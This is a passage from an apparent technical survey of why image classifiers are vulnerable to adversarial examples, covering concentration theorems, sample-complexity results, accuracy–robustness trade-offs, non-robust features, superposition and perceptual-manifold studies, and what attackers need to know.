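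These theorems need a classifier that already makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped that condition. They treated images as points in a cube with *n* dimensions, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, with U = 1 for a class that fills the cube evenly, and suppose the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube. Then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

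1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. Two random points in a cube of 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny by comparison. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem to attackers who want a specific wrong label. With 1,000 classes of equal volume, the attacker needs at most about 1.5 units of extra distance, however many dimensions there are.

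The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies even to a perfect classifier, which gives every point its true label. A perturbation that changes this classifier's output has also changed what the picture shows, so a person would change their answer too. The theorem therefore uses a broader definition of an adversarial example than usual.

The formula is useless for ℓ∞ budgets of realistic size. At ε = 8/255, its lower bound on the probability is negative even if U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions of the cube come close to the bound, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

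*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic description of images. It assumes that all images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of *k* random numbers into a picture, and that the picture never changes by more than L times the change in the numbers. Under these assumptions, more than 80% of images are within 2L of an image with a different label, for any classifier whose classes each cover at most half of the images. If pictures are scaled to have a typical length of about √*k*, then 2L is a small fraction of that length when the generator is smooth (L is small) and *k* is large, so every such classifier is fragile.

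To apply this theorem to real images, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 inputs on CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for any classifier, a quarter of the images have a damaging perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. The measured figure was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, making them roughly 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. A loose bound may explain part of that gap, but the theorem doesn't account for the measured fragility.

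### Real images fill little of pixel space

All of these theorems assume that images spread widely through some smooth space. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their bound could hold for handwritten digits by constructing a region that contained 1% of the MNIST images and lay as far as possible from the rest. Images were on average 6.59 from this region. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. A model could therefore misclassify 1% of digits and still be several times harder to attack than this network, which the geometry of a sphere would rule out.

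The guarantee in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues weakens as U grows. If a class used only half of the range of each colour value, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182, nearly half the diagonal of the cube. Real classes are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of pixels doesn't by itself determine how robust a classifier can be. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible classifier exactly as robust as before, provided ε grows in proportion to the length of the image. CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions, but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the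 complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and the norm.

The main theorem of *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) is that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Robustness also requires the classes to lie apart from one another.

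Human vision is the usual reason to think that photographs meet these conditions. A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people, so if small perturbations do not fool people, at least one assumption behind the inevitability theorems must be false for natural images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either people are fragile too, or no smooth generator with very many inputs can describe natural images.

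Two papers used real image datasets to estimate the limit that concentration of measure places on robustness. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration alone could not explain why existing classifiers fail. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) tightened the estimate. It found that concentration would still allow a robust accuracy above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, about twice the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their network. The estimate does not show whether any training method could find such a classifier.

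Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues carried out the most direct test so far, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures. They estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all the images of a class. For an average class of seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, that volume was about *e* to the power of −80,000, where the full cube has a volume of 1. With classes this small, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless the attacker can change a typical colour value by almost its full range. The estimate is rough, because the researchers had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed and made at least 30,000 images out of them by flipping, cropping, filtering and similar edits. However, it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to guarantee anything about smaller changes.

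Even so, larger images were easier to attack. The team trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, and measured the mean squared change per colour value that PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. As image size rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust networks fell by a factor of about 6 for the food pictures and more than 20 for the computer-generated ones.

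"Easier" here refers to the change per colour value. For the most robust food network, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, but the images became 6.25 times as long, so the perturbation shrank relative to the image. Enlarging digits block by block doesn't change the relative perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand, which suggests that the networks cause the problem. But a larger photograph also contains new detail, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the images or the design of the networks.

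*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same geometric tool to networks with random weights. Training changes the weights, so a result about random networks may not hold for trained ones.

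### How many examples robustness takes

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using a model with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in *d* dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times *d*^(1/4). At that upper limit, the noise in a large enough image is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but the class can still be identified from all the coordinates together.

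A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class and uses the average of all the examples as its weights *w*. A single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Robustness takes more, for the same reason that a linear classifier is easy to attack:

1. A new image from the first class has an average score of about *d*, because each coordinate contributes about 1.
2. An attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁.
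3. After *N* examples, each weight still contains noise of about σ/√*N*. As long as this noise is larger than the signal, ‖w‖₁ is roughly *d*σ/√*N*.
4. The attack fails only if ε*d*σ/√*N* is smaller than *d*, so *N* must exceed about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√*d*.

For a fixed ε, achieving robust accuracy therefore takes on the order of √*d* times as many examples as achieving clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better. Any learning algorithm given fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples has a robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

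The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of image. In a second model, each colour value is either −1 or +1, which roughly describes the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, this removes small perturbations and the extra examples are no longer needed. This may be why researchers had early success with robust networks on MNIST but not on other collections.

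Schmidt and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 labelled its training images correctly even under attack. On test images, it was right 87% of the time when they were unaltered but only 47% of the time under attack. A shortage of training data would produce this pattern.

Two later results show that the missing examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a learner in the same Gaussian model can make up the difference with unlabelled examples that it labels itself. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) contains a similar theorem, in which the number of unlabelled examples matches the number of labelled ones in the original result up to a constant factor.

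All these results concern learning algorithms designed to produce robust classifiers, so they do not imply that a larger training set makes an ordinarily trained network robust. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, transformers trained on the larger ImageNet collection did slightly worse under AutoAttack. The Gaussian model may also be a harder case than photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and colleagues that, wherever a robust classifier exists, a small number of examples contains enough information to identify it.

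### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which no amount of data would help, because the conflict between robustness and accuracy lies in the images themselves. Each image has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals *y* in 95% of images and −*y* in the rest. The *d* weak features are each a random number with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is very small.

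With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. But for an image with the label +1, the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

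A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To do better on clean images, it must follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. They disagree in about 5% of clean images, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those. The attack reverses the weak features, which creates the same disagreement in the 95% of images where the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

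If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95 and 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training on worst-case inputs gives 95% on both.

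In the sphere model, by contrast, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its clean error. Ford and colleagues note that both findings can be true. Clean error may set an upper limit on robustness that current networks are far from reaching, and below that limit, a network can gain robustness while losing accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the conflict between accuracy and robustness in real data. A standard linear classifier for MNIST gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label. When they trained it only on more strongly related pixels, it became more robust without adversarial training but lost some accuracy. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially for MNIST, but reduced it on larger ones, as one would expect if ordinary training needs many examples to learn the weak features.

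Accuracy and robustness conflict in this model because no feature is both perfectly reliable and hard to change. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. People may have such features for everyday objects. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier is possible, but not that it would match the clean accuracy of today's best networks on those benchmarks.

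## Laboratory experiments on what networks learn

Tsipras and colleagues built weak, easily reversed features into their model, so it could not show whether photographs contain such features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for them in real image collections by changing the pictures and labels that a network learns from. Other researchers have since studied how networks store the patterns they learn, and how widely images that receive the same label are spread through pixel space.

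### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but its average does not stay above zero under attack. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

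The main experiment tests whether such faint patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class, and train a fresh network on the resulting collection.
5. Test the fresh network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

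The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture labelled "frog" may still look like a dog. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, a new network trained on this set still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

When the new classes are chosen at random, the perturbation might slightly strengthen some visible feature of the new class. Goh found in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy this way. A second version of the experiment prevents this by making the new class depend on the old one, so that, for example, every cat is relabeled as a deer and every dog as a frog. A network that learned from the visible content would then call a test cat a deer. The fresh network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly,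 which it can only have learned to do from the perturbations. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the second version.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. The adjusted images keep the features that the robust network uses, but their other features no longer correlate with the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test set, though less than the adversarially trained network had. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

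These results suggest why a classifier can cope with natural variation but still fail under targeted attack. Non-robust features are useful on ordinary photographs, so they raise clean accuracy. Fog or a new photographer is not particularly likely to reverse many of these features at once, but an attack computes a change to the image that does.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper in August 2019. In one contribution, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have not been perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He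 also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained only on those pictures classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concluded that wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant copying, and that a copy can do well on real photographs only if the features it copies are useful there. They also pointed to another discussion participant's experiment, in which the copy failed even though the labels agreed with the first network's answers.

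That experiment is in Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack so that each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, towards the right one. This removes patterns the networks have in common. He then repeated the version of the relabelling experiment in which each class moves to the next one on the list. The table shows his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

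| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Retrained network: correct on true labels | Retrained network: agrees with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| PGD that spares ten other networks | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The altered attack worked almost as well on its target, but a new network learned nothing about the true classes from its perturbations. The new network learned from the visible content instead and gave test images the shifted labels. Some perturbations therefore exploit accidents of one network's weights rather than useful patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

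Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's retrained network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it followed the perturbations more often, predicting the true label for 33.2% of images and the shifted label for 27.3%. How strongly a network prefers non-robust features to visible ones evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no obvious non-robust features. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1) with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. It then misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile later, as its decision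 boundary bent around the mislabelled images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and they had already written in their paper that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. They claim that adversarial examples would remain even if every accident of this kind were fixed, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict that claim.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. These features helped little when the network had a task other than labelling, such as filling in hidden parts of an image or generating new images, whereas robust features remained useful. They call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because a shortcut for labelling is enough to make a classifier vulnerable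 to attack. They also found that networks trained without labels on the robust features alone still mostly failed under AutoAttack, which is stronger evidence against the idea that removing non-robust features from the data would be enough.

### Three features in two dimensions

The relabelling experiment shows which patterns a network uses but not how it stores them. Many researchers who study the inside of networks describe a feature as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer produces. The further the list extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A layer with *n* numbers has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If few features are present at any one time, the network can store more than *n* features by using directions that partly overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which each feature slightly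 changes the readings of others.

Suppose a layer has two numbers and has to store three features, with directions

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0.6, 0.8), truck = (−0.8, 0.6).

The network stores an image by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding the results. It reads a feature by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. The feature with the highest reading decides the label. An image with only one feature always gets the right label. For example, a pure cat image gives readings of 1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and −0.8 for truck.

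Now take a cat that looks a little like a dog, and add a weak trace of truck:

| Strength of cat, dog, truck | Stored pair | Cat reading | Dog reading | Truck reading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (1.30, 0.40) | 1.30 | 1.10 | −0.80 | cat |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | (1.06, 0.58) | 1.06 | 1.10 | −0.50 | dog |

The attacker has added nothing dog-like, and cat is still by far the strongest feature. But the truck direction points away from cat and at right angles to dog, so adding a little truck lowers the cat reading without changing the dog reading. With three numbers, all three directions could be at right angles. The readings would then be 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the label would still be "cat".

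Cat's lead over dog in this layer is 0.4 × cat − 0.4 × dog − 0.8 × truck. A change in truck moves the lead twice as far as an equal change in cat or dog, so the most efficient attack lowers cat and raises dog by equal amounts and raises truck by twice as much. Natural images seldom contain that combination, so interference causes few errors on them.

Whether overlap causes the problem depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as their number. If the three directions were evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each reading would be 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the sum of all three strengths, so the strongest feature would always have the highest reading.

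### Experiments on superposition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this kind of example experimentally in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). They generated artificial inputs that contain evidence for each of *k* classes and defined the correct class as the one with the most evidence. A small network had to compress each input into a layer of *m* numbers before classifying it. This definition gives the correct class after any change to the input, so they could distinguish true adversarial examples from changes that make a different class correct.

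For such a network, the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to **v**ᵢ · (**w**ₜ − **w**ₛ), where **v**ᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence, and **w**ₛ and **w**ₜ are the directions along which it reads the original class and the target class. The researchers compared the perturbations this formula predicts with those PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in directions at right angles to each other, and a thousand attacks all failed. When the layer's size was fixed, each increase in the number of classes lowered robust accuracy.

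The same set-up suggests why an attack on one network can work on another. Networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently when the inputs varied independently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When the researchers made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over.

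Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary image collections, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack on one pair of classes would affect the scores of all the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer output two numbers and 0.16 when it output ten. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a successful attack has to move the layer's output towards the target class and away from the original, and with only two numbers, that movement largely determines how every other score changes. The two-number network also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 89% for the ten-number network.

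Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, where the overlaps predicted little, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The effect also occurs in networks without a narrow layer. In these, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

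Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rare features interfere with each other less often when packed together. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally went with greater damage from an attack of a fixed relative size, except for one dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

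Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They used ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several perturbation budgets. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's output by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, but other unusual inputs might do so too.

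Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition and found that it often fails. Their measure, also based on sparse autoencoders, is the effective number of features,

*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total activity that belongs to feature *i*. Four equally active features give *F* = 4, and four features of which one does nearly all the work give a value close to 1. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In large networks with simple tasks, adversarial training increased this number while also improving robustness. It reduced the number when the task was hard or the network small. The ResNet-18 result of Gorton and Lewis fits that pattern, because ImageNet is a hard task for a network of that size. But if robustness can rise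 together with superposition, the total amount of superposition cannot be what decides robustness. It remains possible that adversarial training rearranges the features into less harmful overlaps, as in the evenly spaced example.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He used the toy network with 100 features and 20 numbers, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. He called the 70 weaker features non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. His explanation for the reduced superposition is that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

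The design nearly guarantees that result. The network's error is a squared difference, so losing a strong feature adds about 900 times as much error as losing a weak one. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input. At the highest sparsity, that is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker could erase or invent several weak features at once, so storing them does little to reduce the error of a network trained against that attacker. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so its weak features aren't useful for predicting a label in the sense Ilyas and colleagues intended. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes is possible, but not that it operates in image classifiers.

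### All the images that receive one label

A third line of work ignores the network's inner layers and looks at its answers across the whole of pixel space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it:

PM = { *x* in [0, 1]^D : *p*(class | *x*) > *p*₀ }

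D is the number of colour values, and the threshold *p*₀ is usually 0.9. They collect samples from this set with a search like PGD but without a budget. The search starts from an image whose colour values are each drawn at random between 0 and 1, raises the probability of the class step by step, and stops as soon as it exceeds *p*₀.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

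(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower limit unless the number of samples is enormous.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for a ResNet-50 and was about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls "cat" fill almost the whole space, every picture of a dog must have one nearby. Unlike the related argument from the concentration theorems,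 which concerns the space of images, this one concerns a property of the network that training could change.

To show how dimension affects distance, they replace the set with an ellipsoid of *d* dimensions at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term has a simple origin. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, and the ellipsoid cannot make up that difference in any of the D − d directions in which it has no extent. In their CIFAR-10 example, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

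The second term shows that high dimension alone does not put a shape close to a random image. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but by this formula its squared distance from a random image is about 468, because the ball is small. Even the large ellipsoid in the example is about 7 units away, four times the longest perturbation allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The formula illustrates a tendency and does not predict how easily a real network can be attacked.

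The team also tested CLIP, using a text prompt in place of each class. As a control, they included a prompt of random letters, which describes no image. The samples for this prompt occupied as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000, and all of them looked like noise to people. The high dimension therefore does not come from the richness of the concept.

Next they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class sets, and those sets lay further from random images. The participation ratio was around 250 in the most robust networks. One of them, with a robust accuracy of 71%, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise, and its ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. But another network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network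 can evidently gain considerable robustness while its class sets spread through most of the available dimensions.

### Does the starting noise explain the dimension?

Every sample begins as noise and stops changing at the threshold, so the samples' spread might come from the noise instead of the network. Random noise varies equally in all D directions, and a set of *N* noise images has a participation ratio of about D / (1 + D/N). For a million CIFAR-sized noise images, this is 3,063, almost the same as the estimate of about 3,060 for the ordinary network. For a million ImageNet-sized noise images, it is about 130,800, again close to the figure for the ResNet-50.

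The measured distances support this. For the networks with the highest dimensions, the squared distance between the starting noise and the finished sample was close to zero. Their samples are the original noise with a tiny change, so their dimension must be close to that of noise.

The objection does not make the estimate false, because the finished samples do belong to the class, and images that the network classifies as "cat" with high confidence really are scattered almost as widely as noise. But it does undermine the order of explanation. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the sets lie close to everything because their dimension is high, but the experiment directly establishes only the closeness, and the high dimension follows from it. The link between dimension and distance across the 18 networks is not independent confirmation either, because a search that has to travel further from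 the noise will usually lose more of the noise's dimensions.

This objection applies less to the results for the robust networks. The search moved those samples by a squared distance of up to about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images, so little of the starting noise may remain. The team also started some searches from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in the same order. However, using one threshold for all networks makes the comparison uneven. Ordinary networks often assign real test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically assign 60 to 70%, so a robust network reaches the 90% threshold only on unusually clear examples.

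The comparison with people is uneven too. A person who recognises a cat in an image will still recognise it after a faint change to any of the image's 3,072 colour values. The set of images that people would call cats therefore also extends in every direction, and real photographs are only a small part of it.

An earlier experiment found a similar dimension without using noise. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, started from a training image of another class and searched for the target class by changing the image only along *d* randomly chosen directions. They increased *d* until the search usually succeeded, and took 3,072 − *d* as the dimension of the class. This follows ordinary geometry, where a line and a plane in three dimensions generally meet because their dimensions add up to three. All ten CIFAR-10 classes had a dimension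 above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were usually enough to reach any of them.

In that study, though, networks that were more accurate and more resistant to corrupted images had higher-dimensional classes, whereas in the later work networks that were more resistant to attack had lower-dimensional ones. The two methods measure different things, since the search along random directions may travel any distance. But if both trends hold, the two kinds of robustness go with opposite changes in the dimension of a network's classes, which would help explain why progress on natural variation has brought so little resistance to attack.

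### Causes, correlations and levels of explanation

The strongest causal evidence from real images concerns non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and measured the accuracy and robustness of the resulting networks. The evidence for superposition is equally direct, but only in toy networks. In image classifiers, researchers have varied the width of a layer or the amount of adversarial training and looked for signs of interference. The perceptual manifold studies compare finished networks without varying the dimension or size of a class set, and adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms.

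The explanations could describe one process at different levels. Photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label, a network packs them into a limited number of dimensions, and small changes to many patterns at once can then make the network assign almost any image to almost any class. Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling experiment this way. They suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they consist of features that interfere with each other but are still useful.

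Yet each of these explanations can hold without the others. The linear classifier that adds up thousands of tiny weighted pixel values is easy to attack although it stores nothing in superposition, and Nakkiran's black and white images produce a fragile network without any evident non-robust features. Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the images and on which perturbations the attacker may use, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction.

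Ordinary training on the filtered images that Ilyas and colleagues made with a robust network produces a more robust network. This result could be used to test whether the explanations are levels of one process. If they are, the newly trained network should also have less harmful interference and class sets that lie further from other images, without any adversarial training of its own. If its interference stayed the same, superposition would look more like a separate cause.

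## Attack experiments and what the attacker has to know

Most of the attacks described so far used the target network's own weights, which someone trying to fool a commercial product rarely has. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what an attacker may or may not know: the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, the random numbers a model draws while it runs, and its outputs when queried. If the developer has put a defence in front of the network, the attacker may know the network but not the defence.

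### Full access

An attacker who has the weights can get the slopes for every pixel from one backward pass, and a very small budget can then be enough to defeat the model. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran PGD against a small version of DINOv2 with a budget of 3/255, and accuracy on a collection of everyday photographs fell from 94.89% to 0.00%. Developers also use DINOv2 as a ready-made component for other tasks. Under attack, the score for finding photographs of the same landmark fell from 84.46% to 0.46%, and the score for outlining objects fell from 79.26% to 10.50%.

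An attacker with full access to the model can do anything a less informed attacker can, so attacks with full access should in principle do at least as much damage. When they do less, the search for adversarial inputs has gone wrong. Comparing the two kinds of attack is therefore a useful check on defences.

### Answers to queries

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) divides black-box attacks into those that use the target model's scores, those that use only its final label, and those that work on a surrogate model without querying the target.

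An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate a slope by changing one colour value slightly and measuring how much the score changes. Doing this for every value in a 224 by 224 image takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered image. An attacker with the weights can compute the same slopes in one backward pass. Twenty steps of PGD would take about three million queries. Practical attacks, such as Square Attack, use fewer queries by changing many values at once and keeping the changes that help.

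An attacker who sees only the label learns much less from each query. The label stays the same almost everywhere, so a small change to a typical image reveals nothing. Queries are informative only near the decision boundary, which the attacker has to find first.

Even so, queries sometimes work better than slopes, as when Square Attack found errors in a RobustBench model that the gradient attacks had missed.

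### A surrogate and no contact with the target

To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 images using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, then tested other networks on them. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer. The table gives the share of altered images that each network mislabelled, including any it would have mislabelled unaltered.

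| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
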